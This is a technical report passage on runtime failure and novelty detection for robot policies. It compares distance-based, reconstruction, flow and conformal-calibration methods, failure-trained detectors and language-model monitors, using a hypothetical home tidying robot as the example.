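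Most detectors for learned policies use features from inside the policy's own network, which are the numbers it computes between image and action. Training should have made these features sensitive to things that affect the task, such as the position of a cup, and less sensitive to the cushion. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses features from the part of the network that encodes the images. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses features from the last layer before the actions.

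A detector can't react to anything its features leave out. In *RC-NF*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a segmentation model to outline the objects that matter for the task, then represent each object as a grid of points tracked through the video. This leaves out shadows and wallpaper, and presumably also a dog that walks in without touching anything. The omission can also be accidental. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave their detectors both camera features and the robot's state, and found that the scores sometimes depended mainly on simple facts such as whether the gripper was open.

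### A distance that allows for correlation

Suppose the engineers of the tidying robot keep only two features, the average brightness of the floor and of the walls. Both rise when someone turns on the ceiling light, and in the training images their correlation is 0.8. The robot then records two new images. In image A, the floor and the walls are both 1.5 standard deviations brighter than average. In image B, the floor is 1.5 standard deviations brighter than average, but the walls are 1.5 standard deviations darker.

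A check that allows each feature to vary by two standard deviations passes both images. Yet A shows an ordinary bright room, while B shows a combination that hardly ever occurs in the recordings, perhaps a lamp reflected in a wet floor. The Mahalanobis distance separates the two. Its square is

d²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the list of features of the new input and μ is their average over the training data. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks deviations in directions where the training data vary a lot and enlarges them where the data vary little. For two features that lie z₁ and z₂ standard deviations from their means and have correlation ρ, the formula becomes

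d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

For image A, z₁ and z₂ are both 1.5:

d² = (2.25 − 3.6 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 2.5

For image B, z₂ is −1.5, so the middle term changes sign:

d² = (2.25 + 3.6 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 22.5

If the two features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, about 29% of the training images lie farther out than A, and about 1 in 77,000 lies farther out than B.

Real detectors use hundreds of features or more, and the covariance matrix covers every pair of them. The matrix records which combinations are usual without needing extra trials, but it doesn't record which ones make the robot fail, so it doesn't solve the problem of limits that depend on one another.

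Seligmann and colleagues adapted the distance to vision-language-action models. Such a policy plans a short sequence of future actions, called a chunk, and has a separate set of last-layer features for each action in the chunk. The team computes a mean and a covariance matrix for each position in the chunk and takes the largest of the resulting distances as the score. Using a single mean and matrix for all positions instead lowered the area under the precision-recall curve from 1.00 to 0.67 on a long kitchen task with a policy called X-VLA. That area summarizes, over all thresholds, what share of failures a detector finds and what share of its alarms are right. A perfect detector scores 1.

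### Other ways to score an input

The Mahalanobis distance treats the training data as one cloud around one average. If the team recorded half of its data in daylight and half by lamplight, the average brightness falls between the two, and an image of that brightness gets a low novelty score even though no recording has it. Nearest-neighbor distance avoids this by measuring how far the new input is from the closest training example, or from the k-th closest, so that a single odd recording has less influence. The robot then has to store the training features and search them at every step. PCA-kmeans, a shortcut that Xu and colleagues included in their comparison, replaces the stored examples with 64 cluster centers.

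Reconstruction error is the squared difference ‖x − x̂‖² between an image x and the copy x̂ that a network produces by compressing the image and rebuilding it. Engineers train the network only on familiar images, so it tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, which raises the score. The compression has to be tight, because a network with enough capacity to copy any image would also copy the printed rug well, and the score would stay low.

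Random network distillation is less intuitive. Engineers create a network g with random weights and never train it. They then train another network, f, to reproduce g's outputs on familiar inputs o. The score is how badly f does:

s(o) = ‖f(o) − g(o)‖²

The outputs of g have no meaning and serve only as targets for f. Because f can learn them only from examples, its output is usually wrong where f had no examples, as with the printed rug. Römer and colleagues apply this score to the policy's image features.

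A normalizing flow estimates how probable an input is. It learns an invertible function f that turns training inputs into Gaussian noise, and then

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f(x)/∂x|

where p_Z is the density of the noise and the determinant corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. The score is −log p(x), so improbable inputs score high. The determinant term is hard to estimate when x has many dimensions. Xu and colleagues therefore proposed a simpler score, logpZO, which carries the observation back to noise and takes the squared length of the noise vector.

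Zhou and colleagues apply a flow to their object points and make it depend on the robot's joint positions and the current task, so the same movement of a book can be normal under one instruction and abnormal under another. They trained their detector, RC-NF, on 50 successful demonstrations of each of ten simulated tasks. They then tested it on three staged faults, in which the gripper stays open, the object slips, or the arm heads for the wrong compartment. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal moment scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. RC-NF averaged 0.93, and Xu and colleagues' detector averaged 0.72. OpenAI's GPT-5, which judged the images once a second, reached 0.85 overall but only 0.49 on the wrong-compartment fault, where RC-NF reached 0.97.

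On a real arm, RC-NF responded within 100 milliseconds when someone closed the drawer that the robot was about to use. These are good results, but the team chose the faults, and all of them change how the arm and the objects move relative to each other or to the task. The features describe this motion, not conditions like a wet floor.

When detectors use the same features, the choice of score seems to matter less. Seligmann and colleagues compared three scores on last-layer features in six real tasks with the π0.5 policy. The average area under the precision-recall curve was 0.72 for the Mahalanobis distance, 0.73 for random network distillation and 0.76 for logpZO. Preparing the Mahalanobis score took 70 minutes, compared with 153 and 183 minutes for the other two.

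Changing the features had a larger effect. Policies like π0.5 build each action from random noise, so their last-layer features vary even when the image doesn't. The team removed this variation by using the same noise every time and reading the features at the first step. When they used varying noise and all the steps, the result for random network distillation fell from 0.73 to 0.49.

### Setting the threshold with successful runs

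Engineers have to decide whether a score of 22.5 is high enough to stop the robot. They could calculate a threshold from the formula if the features were Gaussian, but the features seldom are. Most recent robot detectors instead use conformal calibration, which needs only a set of successful runs.

The tidying robot first completes 99 successful runs that the engineers did not use to fit the score. They write down the highest score in each run and sort the 99 numbers. For a false-alarm budget of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest. With n runs and a budget of α, it is the score at position

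k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here k = 100 × 0.95 = 95.

The highest score from a 100th successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any place when all 100 runs are ranked from lowest to highest, if there are no ties. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in places 96 to 100, which has a probability of 5%. This holds for any score, and the features need not be Gaussian.

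It requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, which means that shuffling the order of all the runs wouldn't change the probabilities. Runs in the manufacturer's test apartment are exchangeable with more runs there, but probably not with runs in a customer's home that has darker furniture.

Even when the condition holds, the 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With one particular set of 99 runs, the true rate will usually lie between 2% and 9%. At 5% per run, a robot that picks up 40 objects a day, one per run, would stop unnecessarily about twice a day.

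Small calibration sets cause a different problem. With 20 runs and a 5% false-alarm budget, the formula gives k = 20, so the threshold is the highest calibration score, and one odd run can raise it considerably. With 10 runs, the formula gives k = 11, but there are only 10 scores. Using the highest of them as the threshold guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most 1 in 11.

Seligmann and colleagues had only 20 calibration runs per task, which affected their results. On the kitchen task, the Mahalanobis score detected all of X-VLA's failures but only 1% of π0.5's. Across all tasks and both policies, its detection rate ranged from 1% to 100%, and it raised false alarms in at most 17% of successful runs. They attribute the low detection rates to outliers among the calibration runs.

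### What the guarantee leaves out

Conformal calibration on successful runs doesn't guarantee how many failures the detector will catch. A detector that ignored the camera and gave every run a random score would meet the same 5% limit on false alarms, but it would catch only 5% of failures. Engineers would need a representative sample of failures to guarantee a detection rate, as Römer and colleagues acknowledge, and these detectors are designed to work without one.

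Most of a detector's alarms can be false even when its false-alarm rate is only 5%. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs fail and the detector catches 16 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 successful runs, so only about a quarter of its 65 alarms are correct. In this example, an alarm means the robot is about 25% likely to fail, not 95%. That likelihood is lower when failures are rarer.

The guarantee on false alarms can also fail when the room changes, which is when a novelty detector is supposed to be useful. Xu and colleagues tested their FAIL-Detect method, which combines one of several scores with a conformal threshold, on a two-armed robot that folded towels and cleaned up spills. The spill-cleaning policy had trained with white and gray towels. When the team gave it a green one, the robot usually failed but sometimes succeeded. When they calibrated the threshold only on runs in familiar settings,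 some of the scores flagged every run in a changed setting, even the successful ones.

That result isn't entirely bad, because many of the successful runs with unfamiliar objects were slow or jerky, and Xu and colleagues suggest that some of them perhaps ought to count as failures. Recalibrating in the changed setting helped, but it requires successful runs in that setting, which nobody has for an unforeseen condition. The problem doesn't arise with every change. In simulation, the threshold from familiar runs still worked after the team moved the camera up by 10 cm mid-run.

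With the best-performing score for each test, FAIL-Detect had an average accuracy of about 75% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Accuracy here is the average of the share of failures it detected and the share of successful runs it did not flag, so guessing would give 50%. A manufacturer has to choose one score in advance and should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

### Scores over time

A score can jump briefly when a hand passes in front of the camera. The light monitor waited half a second to avoid reacting to such moments, and a novelty detector can similarly combine scores from several steps. Römer and colleagues add up the scores within a sliding window of recent steps. In their tests, a threshold on single steps flagged most successful runs. Adding up all the scores since the start of the run gave failed runs higher totals partly because they usually last longer than successful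 ones. The detector therefore recognized many failures mainly by their length, which is too late to prevent them.

The threshold can also vary over time. Scores are often lowest at the start of a run, when all runs look much the same, so a constant threshold high enough for the difficult middle part is too lenient at the start. Xu and colleagues average the scores of successful runs at each time step and add a margin, chosen so that, with the required probability, a new successful run stays below the threshold from start to finish.

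Setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores separately for each step gives every step its own 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one over ten independent steps is 40%. Time-varying thresholds also rely on step 50 being roughly the same stage of the task in every run. Seligmann and colleagues decided against them because their drawer task varies widely in length between runs. A tidying robot would have the same problem, since one toy may lie next to its box and another behind the sofa.

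### Adding a check on the robot's actions

A policy may handle an unfamiliar input well, as with the cactus-shaped cup, so some detectors also check its actions for signs of trouble. These checks compare the policy's plans with one another, not with the training data, so they are not novelty detection as this report uses the term. They are closer to an estimate of the model scope.

FIPER, the detector that Römer and colleagues built, has the policy generate many action chunks for the same observation and measures their entropy. Entropy is low when the chunks fall into a few tight groups, such as some that grasp a cup from the left and others from the right. It is high when they scatter in all directions, which means the policy has no clear plan. The team doesn't use variance because it would be high in both cases. FIPER raises an alarm only if both the entropy and the novelty score from random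 network distillation exceed their thresholds.

The team tested it in three simulated and two real tasks, including folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. They also tried three kinds of threshold and a version that raises an alarm if either score is too high. The results below are averaged over all five tasks and over false-alarm budgets from 1% to 10%.

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs |
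|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Separate percentile at each step | 92% | 35% |
| Both scores are high | Conformal, varying over time | 72% | 16% |
| Both scores are high | Conformal, constant | 59% | 13% |
| Either score is high | Conformal, constant | 93% | 57% |
| Either score is high | Conformal, varying over time | 98% | 82% |
| Either score is high | Separate percentile at each step | 100% | 95% |

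Römer and colleagues chose the version in the top row for their main results because it detects failures early and misses few. It uses the shortcut with separate percentiles, so the false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover it, and it interrupts about one successful run in three. The two conformal versions with the same alarm rule also exceed their budgets. One likely reason is that the tests included objects and positions absent from calibration. Another is that the team trained the novelty score on the same runs it used for calibration, which they note, strictly speaking, invalidates the proof.

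VLA-FAIL uses the opposite rule and raises an alarm if either of its scores is high. Besides the Mahalanobis distance, Seligmann and colleagues measure how much the policy's plan changes when it replans. The policy carries out only the first part of each chunk before it plans again, so consecutive chunks overlap in time. The second score is the average difference between the old and new plans over that overlap, divided by the speed of the movement because a 1 cm deviation matters more in slow, precise work. A single change of plan can be harmless, so they smooth this score heavily.

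The comparison of plans worked well when the robot made fast, jerky movements, and the Mahalanobis distance worked better when it repeated the same failed attempt. With the 20 calibration runs, the two scores together detected between 33% and 100% of failures, depending on the task and policy, with false alarms in up to 33% of successful runs. They added only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step. FIPER needs many sampled plans at every step, which Seligmann and colleagues found too slow for large policies in real time.

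The choice between "both" and "either" also changes the false-alarm rate that calibration guarantees. If each score has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, an alarm that requires both scores stays within 5%, while an alarm that requires only one can reach 10%. The extra false alarms may be acceptable for a robot near people, and Römer and colleagues recommend the "either" rule where a failure could injure someone.

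Neither rule helps detect a failure that looks normal throughout. Seligmann and colleagues give the examples of a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction. The white mug case is probably another example, at least until the mug slips out of the gripper.

### Detectors that learn from failures

If engineers have recordings of failed runs, they can train a network to recognize failure directly. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) traces this idea to computer vision work from before deep learning became dominant, and describes a small drone whose monitor learned from past navigation failures.

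*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) predicts failures in vision-language-action models. It uses a small network trained on a policy's last-layer features from several tasks, with each run labeled as a success or a failure. In plots of these features, failed runs from different tasks lay in the same region, which suggests that the features indicate failure in a way that doesn't depend on the task. SAFE sets its threshold by conformal calibration on successful runs, so it has the same guarantee on false alarms as the novelty detectors. Like them, it has no guarantee on how many failures it will detect.

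SAFE estimates something close to the model scope, since its training labels record whether the policy succeeded. It could learn that unusual cups are harmless but that closing the gripper too early is not. A novelty detector has no data to learn this difference from. Gu and colleagues object to treating every unseen situation as a failure, especially for policies meant to carry out new instructions.

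The simulations in *SAFE* support the objection. On tasks the detectors had trained on, the Mahalanobis distance did almost as well as one version of SAFE, with an average area under the ROC curve of 80% against 81% (guessing gives 50%). On new tasks, the Mahalanobis distance fell to 67%, nearest-neighbor distance to 74%, and that version of SAFE only to 78%.

A single label for a whole run is crude, because a robot that drops a carrot at the last moment did everything right until then. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, train their detector so that the highest score in a failed run exceeds the highest score in a successful one, without labelling the decisive moment. On a real arm doing kitchen tasks absent from the detector's training data, its accuracy was 97%, compared with 88% for the better version of SAFE, 84% for logpZO and 63% for the Mahalanobis distance.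 Park and colleagues also gave the distance-based methods examples of failures, so this is not a test of pure novelty detection. The accuracies are averages over permitted false-alarm rates of 15 to 25%, which would be high for a robot in a home.

The new tasks in both studies used the same robot in similar surroundings, so a failed grasp in a new task may look much like a failed grasp in an old one. It is less clear that a policy's features would look the same if a wet floor or a child pulling at the gripper caused the failure. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that recorded failures may not cover those that arise under new conditions, and that collecting them can be expensive and unsafe.

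## Which monitor notices conditions nobody listed

A condition monitor checks only what somebody wrote down. Only a novelty detector can catch some unforeseen conditions, such as the printed rug, but this isn't true of all of them. Suppose the tidying robot runs both monitors, and the novelty detector compares the policy's camera features with those of the training recordings.

| Situation | Condition monitor | Novelty detector |
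|---|---|---|
| A fourth adult sits down on the sofa, and the limit is three. | Alarm, if the people detector counts correctly | Probably no alarm, because the recordings contain many people on sofas |
| A greasy fingerprint smears the camera lens. | No alarm, because no limit covers the lens | Probably an alarm |
| Someone has treated the wooden floor with a slippery polish. | No alarm, because the floor is dry wood | No alarm, at least until the robot slides |
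| A glass vase stands on the lid of the toy box, which the robot is about to open. | No alarm | Probably no alarm, because vases and lids are both familiar |
| The ceiling is black. Every home in the training data had a white one, but the robot tidies normally. | No alarm, which is correct | Probably a false alarm |

The condition monitor does better with the fourth adult and the black ceiling, while the novelty detector does better only with the smeared lens. Neither keeps the vase from falling or the robot from sliding. These cases are invented, so they can't show how often each occurs in real homes, but researchers have measured situations similar to most of them.

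### The smeared lens and the polished floor

A fingerprint on the lens blurs every image in much the same way, and no training recording has that blur. Novelty detectors are good at finding such changes. In *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, Sämann and Gross (2023) took a network trained on simulated street scenes at dawn and added a second part that rebuilds the input image from the network's features. They tested it on other dawn scenes and on scenes in fog, rain, winter and darkness. The reconstruction errors for single images overlapped, so no threshold could separate dawn from the other conditions. When the errors were averaged over 50 images, the two groups no longer overlapped.

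The simulator produced five images per second, so each average took 10 seconds. At 0.4 m/s, the tidying robot would drive 4 m in that time. Averaging is therefore fast enough for a smear, which stays on the lens, but too slow for a child who runs into the room.

The smear can also weaken the condition monitor. If the people detector uses the same camera, it may report an empty room, and every limit on people will appear to hold. The manufacturer could add a check on image sharpness, but only after someone has thought of smears. (The next section describes a flight test with tape on the lens.)

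The polish is a different problem because it hardly changes the image. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) tested a close parallel in *Can you trust your Agent?*, using a simulated robot arm that had learned to move a box to a target. The arm's input was a list of positions and speeds, with no camera image. It succeeded in 99 of 100 runs under the training conditions. The team then made the box 20 times heavier, which changes nothing in the input until the gripper tries to lift it. The arm still delivered the box in 82 of 100 runs, but in 30 of the 100 it dropped the box on the floor or from more than 10 cm above the table.

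The team compared three detectors on these drops. One used nearest-neighbor distance and raised an alarm early enough to prevent 10% of the drops. Another predicted the next several inputs from the previous ones and did so for 13%. The third, called PEDM, predicted the next input from the current one and the arm's action, and did so for 43%. PEDM has an advantage here because a heavy box moves less than expected for a given action.

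In their review, Hodge and colleagues draw the same distinction between changes that affect what a robot observes, such as nightfall, and changes that affect how the world responds to its actions, such as a change in a car's tire friction. A detector that uses only images is suited to the first kind.

Engineers can therefore catch the polish more directly by comparing how far the wheels have turned with how far the robot has moved. This check is an ordinary condition with a limit, such as a difference of at most 10%, and it also works for spilled flour and worn tires. Nobody has to list these causes, because the check detects the slipping they all produce. But the robot has to start slipping before the monitor can raise an alarm, so the check limits the slide but doesn't prevent it.

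### Why a detector can miss a change of meaning

In the vase scene, the room and every object in it are familiar. The recordings include vases on shelves and closed toy boxes, and the new image differs from them mainly in where the vase stands. The danger comes from the relation between the vase, the lid and the robot's next action. The score stays low unless the features encode that relation.

*ImageNet-OOD* tests this weakness in image classifiers. In the usual test sets, photographs of new kinds of objects often come from a different source and also differ in style. The researchers built a set of photographs that shows new kinds of objects while minimizing differences in style. They found that detectors respond more to changes in style than to new kinds of objects, and that recent methods are little better at detecting new kinds of objects. The study concerns single photographs, but many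 robot detectors use similar scores on similar image features, so they probably share the weakness.

A detector can also get an excellent result for the wrong reason. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) trained an anomaly detector called FCDD to separate photographs of damaged and undamaged roads, and it did so almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of about 1. But the two sets of photographs came from different cameras in different places, and Runwal and colleagues conclude that FCDD had mostly learned to tell the image sources apart. It might therefore miss a pothole photographed with the camera used for the undamaged roads.

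*RoboMD* (2024) reports the same pattern for robot policies. The OOD detectors it tested can catch new textures and extreme lighting but miss subtler changes that make the policy fail. They also had high false-alarm rates.

### Why a detector raises an alarm at a black ceiling

Suppose the robot's camera captures part of the ceiling whenever the arm reaches for a high shelf. All the training homes had white ceilings, so the brightness and contrast of that part of the image varied little in the recordings. An image with a black ceiling can therefore have a very high Mahalanobis distance, even though the ceiling's color has no effect on how the arm should grasp a book. The detector can't discount the color because it was fitted only to the recordings, which contain no evidence that ceilings don't matter.

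This kind of false alarm is worse than an occasional one because the robot could stop every time it reaches for that shelf, and the owner would soon look for a way to switch the monitor off.

In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) use the similar example of a drone whose policy is insensitive to color and lighting. They argue that its detector should react to a change that matters for the task, such as more obstacles, but not to a new color scheme.

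Detectors of unfamiliar inputs can raise alarms even when the robot succeeds. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha et al., 2024), two simulated mobile robots close a box together. When the researchers changed the size of the box beyond anything in the training data, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors that compared image features with those of earlier successful runs raised an alarm in every one of those successes. The same type of detector did well on another task, pushing a T-shaped block, because the unfamiliar situations happened to be the ones where the policy failed. A manufacturer can't know in advance which of the two tasks a customer's home will resemble.

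*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) is a newer comparison that covers larger policies. It tested detectors in two simulated settings and on a real arm that had unfamiliar objects, such as fruit or a pan, in the background. Two novelty detectors, logpZO and random network distillation, raised false alarms in 42% and 46% of successful runs. A more capable policy can handle more unfamiliar scenes, so more of a novelty detector's alarms will be false.

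Whether the black ceiling is harmless depends on the whole robot. If the robot finds its position with an upward-facing camera that tracks ceiling lamps and edges, it could lose its way under a black ceiling even though its arm works perfectly. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* recommends judging unfamiliar inputs by how well the whole system can handle them, not by their effect on one model alone.

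### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong outputs

Guérin and colleagues conclude from such cases that OOD detection is the wrong target, because a monitor exists to stop errors before they cause harm. Researchers started looking for unfamiliar inputs because they assumed that a network works on data like its training data and fails on other data. The brightened photographs described earlier contradict both parts of that assumption.

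Their main experiment measures how much a perfect novelty detector would help. The researchers assembled the test sets themselves, so they knew which photographs were unfamiliar and could simulate a detector that rejects exactly those. They tested two network designs on three collections of photographs, each combined with nine kinds of unfamiliar input, for a total of 54 scenarios. The unfamiliar inputs included objects of new classes, images that had been brightened, blurred or pixelated, and images altered to fool the network.

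The perfect detector did best in the 18 scenarios with new classes, because a network can't correctly classify an image whose class it has no label for. Even so, in at least half of those scenarios it missed more than 7% of the network's errors. The missed errors were all on ordinary photographs. With the other kinds of input, it missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many images that the network classified correctly.

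The share of errors that a novelty detector misses depends on how many inputs are unfamiliar, and most inputs in a robot's daily work are familiar. Suppose the tidying robot picks up 1,000 objects. Twenty are unfamiliar, and it drops half of those. The other 980 are familiar, and it drops 2% of them, or about 20. A perfect novelty detector would flag all 20 unfamiliar objects, which would prevent 10 of the about 30 drops and raise 10 false alarms.

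Guérin and colleagues also ranked six real monitors in all 54 scenarios, once by how well they found unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), inputs and once by how well they found errors, and the rankings differed. A monitor called Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors, which the usual OOD comparison didn't reveal. A manufacturer who picks a detector from an OOD ranking may therefore pick the wrong one.

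Results from driving and robotics agree. Sämann and Gross, whose detector separated dawn from all other conditions, found that its score did not also predict the accuracy of the driving network. For the unfamiliar scenes, accuracy even fell slightly as the reconstruction improved. Haider and colleagues scored their three detectors in two ways and averaged the scores over five changes to the robot arm's task, including the heavy box, a larger box and a moving one.

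| Detector | Area under the ROC curve for recognizing the change | Accidents caught in time | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest training input | 0.90 | 52% | 85% |
| Prediction from previous inputs | 0.89 | 55% | 84% |
| PEDM, prediction from input and action | 0.90 | 65% | 81% |

The three monitors all score about 0.9 on the usual measure, but they differ on the measure that matters for safety, and all of them do poorly on it. Timing explains part of the gap. With a moving box, the arm had 68 accidents. Stopping the arm could have prevented only 27 of them, and the alarm had to come an average of about 20 time steps before the accident.

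A practical objection to targeting errors is that engineers need examples of them. These are easy to collect for photographs, because a person has already labeled each image and a computer can count the network's mistakes. With a robot, every example is a failed trial, and engineers have no failed trials for a condition that nobody foresaw.

A monitor can be tested on errors without being trained on them, which weakens the objection. All six monitors in the study by Guérin and colleagues learned only from the classifier's training data. The researchers suggest adapting such a monitor to errors, without adding overhead, by leaving out the training images that the network gets wrong. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. With such images left out, a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught an average of 77% of errors instead of 75%, with almost no loss of precision.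 The gain is small, but it shows that monitoring for errors doesn't require new methods.

Testing a monitor still requires failures, and a robot maker has to stage them. Haider and colleagues point out that, strictly speaking, a staged change is no longer unknown once someone has defined it. The best a team can do is stage many different changes and check whether a monitor tuned without them catches the failures they cause.

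### How far examples of failure carry over

A monitor trained on failures may learn to recognize only the kind of failure it was trained on. Mahato and Ren (2026) tested this in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, using OpenVLA on five simulated tabletop tasks. They ran 100 episodes with normal images and 100 with a black rectangle covering part of every image. The success rate was 57% with normal images and 17% with the rectangle.

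At each step, the researchers recorded the activations at one point inside the network. They fitted a probe, a simple linear classifier, to recognize the steps shortly before a failure. Within the failed episodes with the black rectangle, the best probe ranked those steps above earlier ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.972. A comparison method, which measured how much the policy's actions changed when the image moved slightly, reached 0.496, no better than guessing.

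Then the team applied the same probe, without refitting it, to episodes in which the camera image jumped around. The result dropped to 0.689. The probe had learned something about failure that wasn't specific to black rectangles, but not much. They also tried a shift in color, which led to no failures in 100 episodes, so there was nothing to detect. (That is hard to square with the 43 failures on unaltered images.)

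Even 0.972 is probably too optimistic. Mahato and Ren fitted and tested the probe on the same tasks, with the same starting positions and random seed, so it may have partly recognized the episodes. They say the result shows that the two kinds of step can be separated after the fact, not that the probe can predict failures in new episodes.

The false warnings are a more practical problem. Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from episodes with normal images. In those same episodes, the probe still started an average of 3.32 warnings per episode. The warnings were short and scattered, and were active during only 2.63% of the steps, but a tidying robot that behaved this way would interrupt itself about three times per job. A persistence time like the light monitor's would reduce the number of warnings.

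Two other approaches try to detect errors without needing examples of them. In one, Römer and colleagues fine-tune the same policy twice on the same data, shuffled differently each time, and compare the copies while the robot works. These policies turn random noise into an action in small steps, and a score measures how far the two copies disagree about the direction of each step. The copies tend to agree only where the data determine what to do. The score raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% for the better novelty detector. Its accuracy, by the measure used for FAIL-Detect, was 72%, compared with 64% for that detector.

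Running a second copy made the real robot's policy take about 1.5 times as long, adding 89 milliseconds to each planning step. This method would probably not flag the black ceiling, since both copies would grasp the book the same way. But it could well miss the polish. Römer and colleagues warn that some situations may look simple but be hard because of how objects behave on contact, and two copies trained on the same data can agree on the same mistake.

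Farid and colleagues instead count failures. During training, their method produces a guaranteed upper limit on how badly the policy performs on average in environments like the training ones. If the robot then does much worse in a new place, the place must differ in a way that affects its performance. Suppose the guarantee says that the tidying robot fails in at most 10% of jobs, and it fails in three of its first five jobs in a new home. If the jobs are independent, that would happen less than 1% of the time in a home like those in training. The method can detect the polish, which makes the robot fail repeatedly, but it ignores the black ceiling, which causes no failures. In experiments with a drone in wind and an arm grasping new objects, a handful of trials was enough. But the robot has to fail several times first, which is acceptable when it is handling soft toys but not when a failure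 could injure someone.

### Asking a language model whether something is wrong

Probably none of these scores would prevent the vase from tipping over. A person would see the danger at once, knowing that opening a lid tips whatever stands on it. Large language models have learned a lot of this kind of knowledge from text, so researchers have begun to use them as monitors.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives a language model a written description of a traffic scene and prompts it to reason step by step about whether anything in the scene might cause unsafe or unexpected behavior. The model answers "normal" or "anomaly" with a confidence score. The paper stresses that the model also needs to be told what the particular vehicle can and cannot do. For the tidying robot, the prompt also has to include the robot's next action, because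 a vase on the lid of a box is dangerous only if the robot is about to open the box.

A vision-language model can judge the images directly, without the written description. Runwal and colleagues built such a monitor for cars with Cosmos-Reason1, a 7-billion-parameter model. They define an anomaly as a violation of what the prompt describes as normal driving, not as a statistical deviation from training data. One of their examples is a truck with a cargo of traffic lights, which a car might obey. By this definition, a black ceiling would not be an anomaly, because nothing about it is wrong.

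Speed was the main obstacle. The unmodified model took about 25 seconds per image, and the team cut that to about half a second by compressing the model's weights and computing attention with a faster method. That is fast enough for the robot to look at the box before opening it, but too slow for it to react to sudden events such as a falling vase.

When compressed with a format called NF4, the monitor found only 10.6% of the anomalies in video, although NF4 had been competitive with other formats on still images. Even on still images it wasn't reliable. In a test on photographs of damaged roads, 83% of its alarms were correct, but it found only 47% of the damage. These figures apply to one model on roads and don't transfer to a living room. But compression matters for a home robot too, because it has even less computing power than a car, and its maker should test the exact version that will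 run on it.

Agia and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could detect failures as a real mobile robot pushed a chair, using the task description, the elapsed time and a video of the run so far. It detected 9 of 10 failed runs and raised no false alarms in 10 successful ones. The result is good, but the test was small. A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 26% would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 10 successful runs. The model needed the video. In a simulated task where it received only a single image, it reported a failure in every run, including the successful ones.

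GPT-4o took 14 seconds to answer on average, so Agia and colleagues used it only for slow failures, such as a robot that stalls or drifts away. For sudden failures, they used a fast check of whether the policy's successive plans agree. Together, the two checks detected all 10 failures with one false alarm. Newer models answer faster, but the GPT-5 test described earlier suggests that speed isn't the only limit, since the model did no better than guessing when the arm headed for the wrong compartment. Both tests asked about the robot's progress, whereas the vase case requires judging whether a scene is dangerous before the robot acts.

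Some designs use a language model but lose its main advantage, the ability to describe conditions nobody listed. In *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a vision-language model captions what a mobile robot's camera records, and software then searches the captions for a fixed list of words, such as "firearm", "obstruction" and "hazard". Each word triggers a set response, such as a siren or a new route. If no word matches, the robot treats the scene as normal, so a caption like "a vase on a toy box" would pass. The system is therefore still a condition monitor, although the model can describe a wide range of scenes.

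The researchers tested their robot by placing large printed pictures of bags, hazard signs and blockages along its route, and the pictures reliably set off the alarm. The test shows that the software works from caption to response, but also that the monitor can respond to a picture as if it were the real thing, as the tidying robot's arm does with the printed cars on the rug.

### Limits on place and time

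A condition monitor can catch some unforeseen conditions by checking simple limits that the manufacturer declares. A limit on where and when the robot works excludes many things that nobody has thought of, because most things happen only in certain places and at certain times.

Hodge and colleagues mention a car designed for American roads but imported to Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layout all differ from what its makers expected. An engineer who tried to list these differences would surely forget some. A rule that the car may drive itself only within a mapped area of the United States excludes all of them, including those the engineer forgot.

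The tidying robot's manufacturer could similarly restrict it to rooms where an installer has watched it complete a trial, and to weekdays between 10 a.m. and noon, when nobody is home. No one would then have to list birthday candles, visitors' handbags or a den that children have built from sofa cushions, because these would seldom be in the room during those hours. The robot would work for 10 of the 168 hours in a week, so it would meet about 6% of brief unforeseen events if they were spread evenly over the week, and fewer if most happen when people are home.

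These limits are also easy to monitor. A clock is cheap and almost never wrong, and the robot has to track its position anyway. Checking time or position doesn't require a learned classifier, which would have an operating domain of its own. The fence around an industrial robot is an extreme version of such a limit.

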